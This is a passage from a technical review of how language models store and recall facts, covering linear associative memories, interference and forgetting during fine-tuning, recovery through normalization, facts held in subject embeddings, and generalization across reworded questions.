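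$$\eta\sqrt{S/d},\qquad S=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\rho_j^2 .$$

The accumulated overlap S equals the number of new facts, n, times their mean squared overlap with the old query. The new facts also push the output systematically towards each new answer, but this push does not grow with n if every new fact has its own answer.

The memory forgets the old fact when some wrong answer gains more on the correct one than the old margin m. Treating the random sum as normally distributed, Kaplan and colleagues arrive at

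$$\Pr(\text{forgetting})\approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right),$$

where g is a decreasing function. Forgetting becomes more likely with more new facts, greater overlap or larger steps, and less likely with a larger margin or more dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, a step size of one and 10,000 new facts, an overlap of 0.7 produces a typical disturbance of 2.2, which would swamp a margin of 1. An overlap of 0.03 produces a disturbance of 0.1.

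The derivation keeps the embeddings fixed and assumes that no two new facts share an answer. The second assumption fails in the researchers' experiments, where thousands of invented places share the same countries. They therefore use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much forgetting occurs.

### Overlap measured before training

Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions that it already answered reliably and 8,000 that it could not answer. They then tested it on other questions that it had answered reliably before. They repeated the experiment while training only some of the weights:

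| Weights trained | New facts learned | Old facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 78% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94% | 78% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 96% |

Fine-tuning by itself did little harm, and recall fell only when the model learned new facts. Accuracy fell by about 21 percentage points on facts that the model had answered correctly under some prompts but not others, compared with 13 points on facts it had answered reliably. This is what one would expect if the less reliable facts had smaller margins.

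This pattern fits interference, but the model could also be running out of capacity or learning to answer whether or not it has the relevant knowledge. To separate these explanations, the researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some places had names recombined from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds add the same number of facts and train the model to answer in the same way, so only the interference explanation predicts a difference between them.

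After a million new facts were added, recall of real places had dropped by 39 percentage points when the new facts used name-like places and by about 4 when they used identifiers. The model had learned all the new facts in both cases. Using invented names or random labels as the answers instead of countries made almost no difference, so the damage depended on the queries and not on the answers.

The researchers also made two intermediate kinds of name by swapping one or two parts of a name-like place for random ones. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for each kind of name and its vectors for real cities. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind:

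| Kind of name | Overlap with real cities before training | Loss of recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The order of the overlaps correctly predicted the order of the losses. But inserting these overlaps directly into the formula gives wrong predictions when the number of facts differs. A million identifiers with a mean overlap of 0.45 give an S of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places give at most 10,000. By the formula, the identifiers should have done more damage than the places, but they did less.

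A likely reason is that all of these vectors share a large common component, which raises every overlap. The researchers spread the new places about evenly over the countries, so the changes along the common component from adding the new facts would have largely cancelled, leaving only the damage from more specific similarities.

### Learning new facts with less damage

If a model only has to learn a new task or style, developers can train the attention layers alone. In this experiment, that kept nearly all the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. When the model should learn new facts, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass over familiar questions to teach it the question format, and kept a frozen copy. They then continued training on all the data, penalizing the model whenever its answer probabilities moved away from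 the copy's.

The model learned 93 per cent of the new facts and still recalled 91 per cent of the old ones, compared with 78 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Methods that restrict changes to the weights did much worse. The best of them, a low-rank adapter, kept 83 per cent of the old facts.

The linear memory suggests that this is because weight changes of the same size can affect many old queries or none, so a limit on size does not single out the harmful changes, whereas a penalty on answer probabilities directly opposes harmful changes in scores. The penalty applies only to the training questions, but it also helps old queries that overlap with them. Restricting it to the 76 tokens to which the copy assigned the highest probabilities worked almost as well as using all tokens, while using 76 random tokens did not help.

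Self-distillation also reduced forgetting on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses that contains facts only incidentally. Recall fell 1.7 percentage points from its peak with self-distillation, compared with 7.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. The test had only 229 questions, but the difference is large enough to be convincing.

### Facts that return without retraining

The forgetting in these experiments was gradual and lasted as long as training continued. *How do language models learn facts?* reports a faster kind. When a model was fine-tuned on biographies of new people, its recall of earlier people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the training data reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial drop.

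Such a collapse doesn't necessarily mean that the facts are gone. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for lost performance that a little retraining on old examples can restore. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that old facts can return even when training continues on new facts alone.

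Small transformers were trained on two populations of 2,000 invented people, A and B, until the models recalled every fact. For each attribute, such as birthplace, the possible answers were split in half, one half for each population. The models were then fine-tuned on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

In a transformer with feed-forward layers, recall of population A's facts fell from 100 to 53 per cent within 30 steps, returned to 93 per cent and then slowly declined to 75 per cent. Recall of population B's facts hardly changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

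In a version without feed-forward layers, recall of A's facts fell to 12 per cent because the model had started to rank B's answers higher for everyone. It had not confused A's people with one another, since the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half for 86 per cent of these facts.

### Why the old facts move together

A plain linear memory can produce this collapse if the queries have something in common. Queries about birthplaces, for example, share the words around the name. Palit and colleagues represent this by building each query from a shared vector c and a random vector r_i, both of length one:

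$$e_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\;c+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;r_i .$$

In many dimensions the random parts are nearly orthogonal, so any two queries overlap by about α. Every new fact therefore pushes every old fact with about the same strength. For orthogonal answer embeddings, one gradient step on all the new facts changes the score of answer j, for every old query, by about

$$\eta\,\alpha\,(q_j-\bar p_j).$$

Here q_j is the share of new facts whose correct answer is j, and p̄_j is the average probability the memory currently gives j on the new queries.

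Suppose there are 32 answers, 16 in each half, and α is 0.5. If the memory initially gives every answer equal probability for new people, p̄_j is 1/32 for every answer, while q_j averages 1/16 in B's half and is zero in A's. The step raises the score of an answer in B's half by η/64 on average and lowers the score of each answer in A's half by η/64. After enough steps, B's answers can overtake A's for all the old queries, although the ranking within A's half stays nearly the same.

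The formula also explains why some cases show no collapse. If the new answers come from both halves, q_j and p̄_j are similar and the push largely cancels. If α is zero, there is no common push.

But a plain linear memory cannot undo the shift, so it reproduces interference and the collapse but not the recovery. An answer from A's half is never correct for a new person, so its q_j is always zero and each step can only lower its score. The combined score of B's answers can only rise. These changes get smaller as the memory learns the new facts, but they never reverse.

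### How normalization brings them back

The recovery requires normalization, a step in transformers that rescales vectors to a standard size. In the minimal model that Palit and colleagues studied, one matrix turns the query into a hidden vector, the hidden vector is rescaled to length √d, and another matrix turns it into scores:

$$h_i=W_1e_i,\qquad \text{scores}=W_2\,\frac{\sqrt d\;h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert}.$$

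Without the rescaling, this would be a linear memory. The researchers removed or changed each ingredient in turn:

| Version of the model | Recall of population A's facts |
|---|---|
| All three ingredients | Collapse, partial recovery, slow erosion |
| No shared component in the queries | Gradual forgetting only |
| New answers from both halves | Gradual forgetting only |
| No normalization | Collapse without recovery |

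Replacing the normalization with a function that sets negative numbers to zero also prevented recovery, so not every nonlinearity will do.

Each new fact's hidden vector has a part along the common shift, of size s, and a part of its own, of size σ. For simplicity, we assume that s and σ are each the same for all new facts. Normalization rescales the vector to a fixed length, so a larger shift makes the fact's own part smaller. If s equals σ, for example, the fact's own part shrinks to 71 per cent of the size it would have without the shift.

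The shift then changes at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,m_{\text{shared}}-s\,m_{\text{own}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}} .$$

The quantity m_shared measures how much the shift direction favours the correct answers to the new facts, and m_own measures how much the parts specific to each fact favour them. Both compare the correct answer with the probability-weighted average of all answers, whereas the margin used elsewhere compares it with the strongest competitor.

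Early in fine-tuning, m_shared is positive because a shift towards B's half makes the correct answers more probable. As the shift grows, answers in B's half begin to outscore the correct answers for A's facts. Once nearly all the probability lies in B's half, m_shared is close to zero, because shifting further does not separate the correct answer from the others in that half.

The shift keeps growing anyway, because m_own is still negative. The own parts of the new facts point strongly to wrong answers, so shrinking them lowers the loss. The term −s m_own is therefore positive, and at first a larger shift also grows faster.

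Meanwhile the model slowly learns the individual facts. A new fact's own error changes its hidden vector with weight 1/n, while the error that all new facts share changes it with weight α. In the minimal model, with 128 new facts and an α of 0.5, the shared weight is 64 times larger. When the own parts point to the correct answers, m_own becomes positive. Shrinking the own parts then raises the loss, so training reduces the shift. The old facts share this shift, so the model starts to recall them again as well.

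Without normalization, the equation reduces to ds/dt = α m_shared. It has no term that could counteract the shift, which matches the result for the plain linear memory.

In simulations, recall of A's facts fell to 17 per cent. Removing only the part of the change in W₁ that acts on the shared vector c restored recall to 100 per cent, so the information was still stored. A version of the equation that tracks each new fact separately predicted the size of the shift to within 1 per cent of its range.

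### Why recovery is incomplete

Errors on the new facts drive the removal of the shift, so the removal slows as the model learns those facts and can stop before the shift is gone. The output matrix W₂ also remains partly biased toward B's answers. Holding W₂ fixed during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy from 56 to 61 per cent.

The random parts of the queries cause slower but more lasting damage. They overlap slightly, so each old fact drifts in its own direction, and normalization does not systematically reverse this drift. This is the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe. When the minimal model got one of A's facts wrong, it gave the answer from the new fact with the most similar query twice as often as the answer from a random new fact.

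Preventing the collapse therefore does not prevent erosion. Removing the shared component from every training update eliminated the collapse, but after 5,000 steps the model recalled 45 per cent of A's facts, compared with 51 per cent when the component was left in. Rehearsal also reduced the collapse more than the erosion. Repeating 16 of A's 128 facts during fine-tuning raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17 to 50 per cent, but raised their final recall only from 54 to 62 per cent.

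The two studies also differ in how the vectors for old facts moved. In Kaplan and colleagues' study, the vectors for old places rearranged relative to one another, whereas in Palit and colleagues' study, the vectors shared a large movement. The choice of answers may explain this difference. Kaplan and colleagues used the same countries for old and new places, but Palit and colleagues chose new answers that A's facts never used.

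### The same shift in trained transformers

The transformers trained on biographies behaved much like the minimal model. For each attribute, the researchers calculated the average change in the scores of A's facts since the start of fine-tuning and subtracted it from every fact's scores. In the transformer with feed-forward layers, this raised recall at its lowest point from 53 to 99 per cent.

The timing of the collapse also fits. Changing the attention-only transformer's step size and batch size moved the bottom of the collapse from step 34 to as late as step 100, but the model had always learned between 36 and 44 per cent of the new facts by then. That percentage depends on the number of new facts. With 125 new people instead of 500, the bottom came only after the model had learned 89 per cent. The required accuracy also depended on the number of new facts in the minimal model, although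 the shift always peaked when m_own became positive.

A pretrained language model is a harder test because nobody designed its queries to share a component. Palit and colleagues used OLMo 2, an open model with one billion weights, which recalled 87 per cent of 422 existing facts before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned it on facts about either invented people with random attributes or little-known real products and their manufacturers. No new answer began with the same token as the answer to an existing fact.

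They also tested whether the common shift was responsible. In the linear memory, the part of the update that all new facts share is a single outer product of their average error with c. Early in fine-tuning it should therefore dominate the singular value decomposition of the weight change. The researchers subtracted the largest singular component from the change in each of 112 weight matrices and tested the result without training it further:

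| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after removal | New facts recalled | New facts after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size did not change recall of the old facts. The removed component made up only about 15 per cent of the squared size of a typical weight change but accounted for most of the collapse.

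The removal also erased many new facts, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check this, the researchers compared edited and ordinary models that recalled equally many new facts. When both recalled 34 per cent of the facts about real products, the edited model recalled 88 per cent of the old facts and the ordinary one 73 per cent. The removal therefore did more than reverse part of the training.

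The model recovered some old facts as training continued on invented people, but not on real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type helps to predict its manufacturer, as a car model is likely to come from a carmaker. The shift would then remain useful for the new facts, so training would not reverse it. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways and the researchers tested only one pretrained model. The recovery was also modest, since the model still recalled fewer than half of the old facts at step 400.

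### Does the model stop attending to the name?

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, propose instead that learning new facts makes a model attend less to the name in a question. They trained Qwen 2.5 on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on questions about people's birth years, death years, majors and universities. When all the fine-tuning questions of one kind were about unfamiliar people, accuracy on that kind of question about familiar people fell by more than half, and attention to the names also fell.

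Ending the training with a small set of familiar facts restored both attention and accuracy. Mixing the same facts in throughout worked less well.

The errors also spread to other tasks. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 percentage points on tasks with similar wording, but by only 6 to 7 on tasks with different wording, whether or not the meaning was the same. A linear memory would show this pattern if similar wording made the queries overlap, so the pattern is not evidence for the attention explanation over interference.

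The researchers also reduced the errors by penalizing changes in the outputs of the attention layers. But these outputs depend on both which tokens the layers attend to and what they copy from those tokens, so the experiment does not separate the two.

Other results suggest that what the model copies matters more than where it attends. In *How do language models learn facts?*, attention patterns stayed stable while recall collapsed, and a small network without attention reproduced the main effects. Palit and colleagues traced only 3 to 11 per cent of the common shift to the query-key weights, which determine where attention goes. Nearly all the rest came from the value-output matrices and, where the model had them, the feed-forward layers. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the feed-forward layers, the model forgot as much as when they trained everything. These results weaken the attention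 explanation but don't rule it out, because attention can shift when its inputs change, even if its own weights stay fixed.

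## When the embeddings are learned too

The basic model keeps every embedding fixed, so W has to store all the facts. Nichani and colleagues argue that a single layer can't adapt an embedding to the facts that layer stores, because the rest of the network uses the embedding too.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, make the same assumption when they define capacity. They fix a set of query and answer embeddings and ask how many weights a layer needs to store any possible list of facts about them. They also constructed feed-forward layers that work for embeddings of any shape. Clustered embeddings reduced the margins, which caused errors because attention passes on slightly noisy queries. Replacing one of these layers with another built from a different list of facts changed the transformer's answers with almost no side effects, although the embeddings stayed the same.

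Ordinary training, however, changes the embeddings and the layers at the same time, so the facts can end up in either.

### What changes when queries can move

If gradient descent can also change the query embedding e_i, each step moves it in the direction

$$p_i\,W^\top\Bigl(u_i-\sum_j p(j\mid i)\,u_j\Bigr),$$

where u_i is the embedding of the correct answer. This raises the score of the correct answer relative to the others. Two queries with the same answer, such as the currencies of France and Italy, move in similar directions and become more alike. The loss is no longer convex, because each score now multiplies trained numbers by other trained numbers.

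In the extreme case, W is the identity matrix, which does nothing, and each query has the same vector as its answer. In the earlier example with three capitals in two dimensions, the queries for France, Japan and Italy have the vectors for Paris, Tokyo and Rome. Unlike the Hebbian matrix, this memory gets all three right, with margins of 0.2, 1 and 0.2. This works for any number of facts if the answers have different vectors of length one, because such a vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other vector of that length. The margins shrink as more vectors are added to the same space, but the capacity of W no longer limits the number of facts, because the facts are now stored in the query vectors.

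A transformer can't use this trick directly, because it has one vector for France and many questions about it.

### Several facts in one subject vector

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* how one vector can hold the answers to many questions. Their task has S subjects and R relations. Each relation pairs the subjects at random with the same pool of S answers, so one person's birthplace can be another's workplace. The subject-relation task of Nichani and colleagues excluded such cases.

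In the construction, a subject's vector consists of R blocks, and each block contains a code for the answer under one relation. The relation in the question determines which block the feed-forward layer passes on. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero can make this selection. Let x be a number between 0 and 1 in some block, and let g be 1 for the requested block and 0 for all others. Then

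$$\max(0,\;x+g-1)$$

equals x in the requested block and zero everywhere else. The layer contains this selection rule but no facts.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that d = 6R log S + 1 dimensions are enough. Codes for S answers stay distinguishable if their length grows with the logarithm of S, so each doubling of the number of subjects adds the same number of dimensions. The width of the feed-forward layer also grows only as R log S.

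Gradient descent found solutions with a similar structure. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, a one-layer transformer recalled all 65,536 facts with 128 dimensions, but it needed 512 when the subject embeddings were fixed at random values. In another experiment, with eight relations and a feed-forward layer four times as wide as d, the required dimension grew like the logarithm of the number of subjects S with trained embeddings and like the square root of S with fixed ones. The square root agrees with the capacity results for fixed embeddings, because the number of weights in this layer grows like d² and must grow at least as fast as the number of facts.

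The researchers then tested whether the trained layer works as a general selector. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the subject vectors to the answer vectors. They froze the trained model, drew a new set of random facts, and calculated subject vectors that these maps would convert to the new answers. Without further training, the model answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly. A model trained with fixed embeddings scored near chance on this test because its facts were stored in the layer. The researchers had written the new facts into the vectors, so the layer did not infer them. The experiment reverses the one by Garcia and colleagues, who changed the facts by replacing the layer and keeping the embeddings.

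Where a model stores its facts also affects its mistakes. A model with 48 dimensions and trained embeddings was 59 per cent accurate. In 84 per cent of its errors, it gave the right answer to a different question about the same subject, such as a person's workplace instead of their birthplace. A model with fixed embeddings and similar accuracy did this in 39 per cent of its errors. In the "some capital" stage of training, a model makes the opposite mistake, using the relation but ignoring the subject.

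### Counting every parameter

The size of the embedding table offsets the large saving that the logarithmic dimension appears to offer. The table contains 6R log S numbers for each of S subjects, or about 6N log S numbers for N = SR facts. A linear memory at its limit needs a matrix with about 2N ln N numbers. Both sizes grow as the number of facts times a logarithm, as the earlier counting argument requires. Ravfogel and colleagues also note that the total number of parameters is similar.

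In their experiment with 16 relations, the smallest models to recall everything had the following sizes, leaving out the attention weights:

| | Subject embeddings trained | Subject embeddings fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 128 | 512 |
| Feed-forward weights | 0.13 million | 2.10 million |
| Subject embeddings | 0.52 million | 2.10 million |
| Answer embeddings | 0.52 million | 2.10 million |
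| Total | 1.18 million | 6.29 million |

Training the subject embeddings saves parameters here. The exact factor is uncertain because the researchers tested only a few sizes, and a third of the numbers in the larger model are random and store no facts. The smaller model stores about 0.6 bits per parameter. The linear memory stores far less when its embeddings are counted, because it uses a separate vector for every query and stores no facts in those vectors.

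Storing information in the embeddings also reduces computation. To answer a question, a model reads only the subject's row of the embedding table, but it has to multiply by every weight in an ordinary feed-forward layer.

### Chains of facts

A question such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" requires two facts in a row. Ravfogel and colleagues constructed three kinds of transformer that can follow a chain of k relations. Ignoring constants, their sizes are:

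| Method | Layers | Embedding dimension | Feed-forward width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact in each layer | k | k + log S + log R | SR |
| Store the answers to all chains in the subject vector | k | R^k log S + k | R^k log S |
| Write out each intermediate answer | 1 | R log S + k | R log S |

With ten relations there are 1,000 possible chains of length three, so a subject vector that stores all their answers becomes very long. Writing out the intermediate answers avoids this, because each written answer becomes a new input token whose own vector contains the next fact. The researchers also proved that a model that answers directly needs either more weights or larger embeddings to handle long chains, although their bound is loose for embeddings of intermediate size.

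The experiments used one-layer models with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions. Models that wrote out the steps were almost perfect even with four steps and 16 relations. Models that answered directly got much worse as the number of steps and relations increased. Freezing the embeddings ruined performance in nearly all cases, whether or not the model wrote out the steps.

### Finding a route from its single steps

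Some sets of facts allow a shortcut. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a network shaped like a railway map, with many separate lines leading out of one central station. The models memorized which stations are adjacent, in both directions. For 75 per cent of the lines, they also learned to name the first stop after the centre when given the last station. They were then tested on the same task for the remaining lines.

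This should be very hard for a model that stores only a lookup table of adjacent stations. With orthogonal embeddings, the first and last stations of a line have a score of zero because they are not adjacent. The model would have to look up the station before the last one, then the one before that, and so on, without outputting the intermediate stations. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect the time needed to learn such a chain from its final answer to grow exponentially with its length, because a partly correct chain gives no better answers than a wrong one.

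But the transformers reached up to 100 per cent accuracy on the unseen lines, in networks with as many as 50,000 stations and lines of six to ten steps. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, also succeeded, while models with frozen embeddings failed.

In the trained embeddings, stations on the same line had similar vectors, even if no training example contained both. The model therefore only had to choose the centre's neighbour whose vector was most similar to the last station's. The researchers call this geometric memory. Its simplest version has no matrix W and scores two stations by the dot product of their embeddings. The result is compatible with the large capacity needed to store all chains in a subject vector, because each line has only one first stop, whereas a subject with R relations has R^k chains.

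### Why the vectors form a map

Memorizing adjacent stations does not require such a map, so Noroozizadeh and colleagues looked for a reason why one forms. They rejected several explanations:

- Questions about routes are not necessary, because a map also formed when they trained only on adjacent stations.
- Lack of capacity is not the reason either. On small networks, the same models could store all the links in one trained matrix when the embeddings were frozen.
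- Nor is the map easier to find. In one small example, a lookup table formed after two training steps and a map after about 100.
- The map is not much more compact. For networks with as few links as these, a lookup table needs at most twice as many bits.

They then studied a simpler model that has only a table of embeddings and uses dot products as scores. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of adjacent stations and 0 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors a_k and eigenvalues λ_k give

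$$A=\sum_k\lambda_k\,a_ka_k^\top,\qquad A^n=\sum_k\lambda_k^n\,a_ka_k^\top ,$$

and each entry of Aⁿ counts the routes of n steps between two stations. If one eigenvalue is twice as large as another, its weight in A⁵ is 32 times as large. The leading eigenvectors therefore describe which stations are connected over long distances. After training with cross-entropy, the embeddings consisted mainly of the leading eigenvectors of a matrix closely related to A. This happened even with 100 dimensions, more than the number of stations, so a shortage of dimensions did not cause it.

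No one has yet proved why cross-entropy training favours these eigenvectors. The simple model also cannot store an ordinary lookup table, so it does not explain why a deeper network learns a map instead of a lookup table.

Other experiments found no map in some networks. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained small transformers to name a node that follows a given node in networks of 60 nodes. All the models memorized the links almost perfectly, but in chains and rings the distance between two nodes' vectors was almost unrelated to their distance in the network (rank correlation 0.04). The correlation was 0.63 in networks that combined local links with some randomly placed long-range links. Reddy and colleagues suggest that because the nodes in more regular networks are interchangeable, training can produce many different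 arrangements of the vectors.

The two groups may disagree partly because they use different criteria to recognise a map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues sometimes found a zigzag pattern, in which adjacent nodes had very different vectors and nodes two steps apart had similar ones. They count this as geometric memory because the vectors still contain the network's structure, but a measure based on distances could miss it. They also consider the associative view sufficient for unrelated facts.

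### One linear map for a whole relation

Real language models also seem to hold facts in subject vectors, at least in their middle layers. The evidence comes from linear relational embeddings, an idea that Paccanaro and Hinton proposed around 2000. A single matrix W_r and a single vector b_r represent a whole relation:

$$o\approx W_r\,s+b_r .$$

Here s is the subject's vector, and the model predicts the answer from the vector o. A linear associative memory adds one outer product for each fact, whereas W_r is the same for all subjects and has to extract the answer from s.

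Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps in GPT-J and two other models. They took s from the last token of the subject's name and estimated W_r by averaging the derivative of o with respect to s over eight examples. For 48 per cent of the 47 relations they tested, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. They also used the inverse of the map to change s so that the model gave a different answer, which is evidence that the model uses the information the map extracts from s.

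The maps worked much worse on subject embeddings from before the first layer, so the early layers must add information to the vectors. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, point out that these layers could add it by lookup. An associative memory would then supply the facts that a linear map later extracts.

Ravfogel and colleagues found linear maps in newer models too. They tested Qwen3-14B and two Llama models on Wikipedia facts that the models could recall. The maps ranked the first token of the correct answer highest in 53 to 55 per cent of cases, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always choosing the most common answer. This test shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the models use it.

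Some relations have no such map. Hernandez and colleagues found no linear method that matched more than 6 per cent of GPT-J's answers about company chief executives, although the model named 69 of the executives correctly. In OLMo 3 7B, a more recent open model, Rohweder and colleagues found that the map matched 87.5 per cent of the model's answers about capital cities and 7.5 per cent of its answers about people's fathers.

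One hypothesis is that a linear map works if the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. A test of this hypothesis estimated which words the vector makes likely after a neutral prompt, "[subject] is known for", without using the relation or its answers. It then measured how high the model's answer to the actual question ranked among these words. Across 28 relations, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the linear map's success. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. For OLMo, how often the subject and answer occurred in the same training documents was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.46.

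The number of possible answers also matters. A linear map did well at matching first names to genders, although no name is known for its gender, because there are only two possible answers. It did even worse on fathers, mothers and chief executives than their prominence would predict, because almost every subject has a different answer. Within a relation, prominence predicted the map's success on individual facts only weakly, with a typical correlation of 0.24, partly because the model confused some people with better-known namesakes.

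### When stored facts help with new ones

A memory trained on random, independent pairs can only guess the answer to a new query. With orthogonal answer embeddings, the Hebbian rule gives answer j the score

$$s_{j,\text{new}}=\sum_{k\,:\,\text{answer }j}e_k\cdot e_{\text{new}},$$

where the sum runs over all stored queries with that answer. If the query embeddings are random, these overlaps have nothing to do with the correct answer. A better matrix or learning rule would not help, because the stored pairs contain no information about the new one. The same is true of the 65,536 random facts in the experiment with learned embeddings, which the model had to memorize one by one.

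Generalization becomes possible when queries with the same answer have similar vectors. Suppose a memory stores arbitrary emblems for 40 towns, a crab for each of 20 European towns and a zebra for each of 20 Asian ones. The query for Munich, which is not stored, overlaps by 0.5 with each European town and by about 0.03, with random sign, with each Asian one. The crab's score for Munich is then 20 × 0.5 = 10, while the zebra's is typically within 0.14 of zero. If every town had a different emblem, the same overlaps would cause interference.

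Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, ran an experiment of this kind on 11 language models with 2 to 27 billion weights. They took 70 existing relations, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with a random animal. They fine-tuned the models on some of the subjects without mentioning the original relation, then tested them on the remaining subjects.

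Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze had measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the original answer from the subject's vector. Within each model, this accuracy correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well the new relation generalized. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, the numbers of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects occur in training text. Recall alone correlated less strongly with generalization, at 0.63 to 0.74. A model can therefore recall a fact reliably and still fail to generalize from it. Mehri and Schütze call such facts "inert" and use "active" for facts that support generalization.

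This close relationship is partly unsurprising, because the classifier and the fine-tuned model both learn categories from some subjects and apply them to others. But fine-tuning could change every weight, so it is informative that it succeeded mainly where a linear reading of the old vectors already worked. The errors are further evidence of the relationship. When the researchers converted wrong animals back into the original answers, the classifier's top three answers accounted for 21.5 per cent of the errors, compared with 8.8 per cent after they shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. The original model's top three accounted for 11.5 per cent, compared with 7.3 per cent after shuffling.

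The experiment required at least five subjects for each answer, so it could not include relations such as the one between a country and its capital. Each capital belongs to one country, so a model that has learned a new label for Paris has no other country to apply it to.

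## Reworded, reversed, multi-step and unanswerable questions

People rarely ask about a fact in the same words a model saw in training. They may reword the question, reverse it, ask a question that combines two facts, or ask about someone who does not exist. In each case, a linear associative memory's response depends on how the new query overlaps with the stored ones, so we can calculate that response and compare it with what language models do.

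### One fact in several wordings

Suppose that training presents a fact in M wordings. Each wording has its own query vector, any two of these vectors overlap by ρ, and queries about other facts are orthogonal to them. Training treats the wordings alike, so W contains the outer product of the answer with each of them at equal strength. The answer's score is then proportional to 1 + (M − 1)ρ for a trained wording and to Mρ for a new one. The margin on a new wording, as a share of the margin on the trained ones, is

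$$\frac{M\rho}{1+(M-1)\rho}.$$

The number of repetitions does not appear in this formula. Repeating a sentence raises both margins, but only more wordings raise the share. Take an overlap of 0.1, 100 possible answers and a margin of 12 on the trained wordings, which gives the correct answer a probability above 99.9 per cent there. On a new wording, the memory does as follows:

| Wordings in training | Share of the trained margin | Probability of the correct answer |
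|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 36% | 42% |
| 30 | 77% | 99% |

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a similar effect in transformers. They invented 100,000 people and wrote biographies of six sentences, which gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained a model on the biographies, fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half:

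| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same sentence order | 41% |
| One wording, five sentence orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled sentences | 96.6% |

The model with one biography per person had memorized the details. Given the preceding text, it predicted the first token of each one with over 99 per cent accuracy. Larger models and as many as 1,350 passes over the biographies did not help, as one would expect if models need variety rather than repetition.

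To look for the cause inside the models, the researchers trained a linear classifier to read a person's details from the model's last layer at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only 2 per cent of the time until the text reached the point just before the employer's name. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and the university, and a question that contains only the person's name shares little of that text. With five shuffled biographies per person, the classifier was almost perfect as soon as the person's name had appeared. This account also fits the exception among the single biographies, the birth date, which always came directly after the name and about which the model answered 33 per cent of the questions.

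Two further results do not fit a memory with fixed query vectors. When only some people had varied biographies, accuracy also rose for the people who had just one. When the questions about half of the people were in the training data from the start, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6 per cent with only one biography each. In both cases the transformer must have learned something general about how to build a query from a name.

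*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) also found that variety helps when teaching facts to trained models. It compared repeating one statement with training on varied examples of the same fact. Repetition left a large gap in accuracy on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others, and varied examples narrowed the gap to 3 or 4 percentage points. Varied recall questions and paraphrases helped even when the training data included no worked examples of applying the fact.

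Rewording questions can change which ones a model answers correctly, even when its overall scores barely change. Calderon and colleagues asked questions both in words close to the source text and in more natural ones, and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests on 13 models. But they compared the overall distribution of scores, in which gains on some facts can cancel losses on others. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which also tested 13 models, looked at individual questions. Average accuracy again changed little, but some models switched between right and wrong answers on more than 23 per cent of the questions in a benchmark. The linear memory would do the same if rewording raised some margins and lowered others, because only facts with margins near zero would flip. The models often answered at least one paraphrase correctly, and having a model write its own paraphrase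 of the question recovered some of the lost answers.

### Asking for the subject

A reversed question gives the answer and asks for the subject. If A is the subject and B the answer, training adds a multiple of the outer product of u_B with e_A to W. When B is the query, this product gives A a score of

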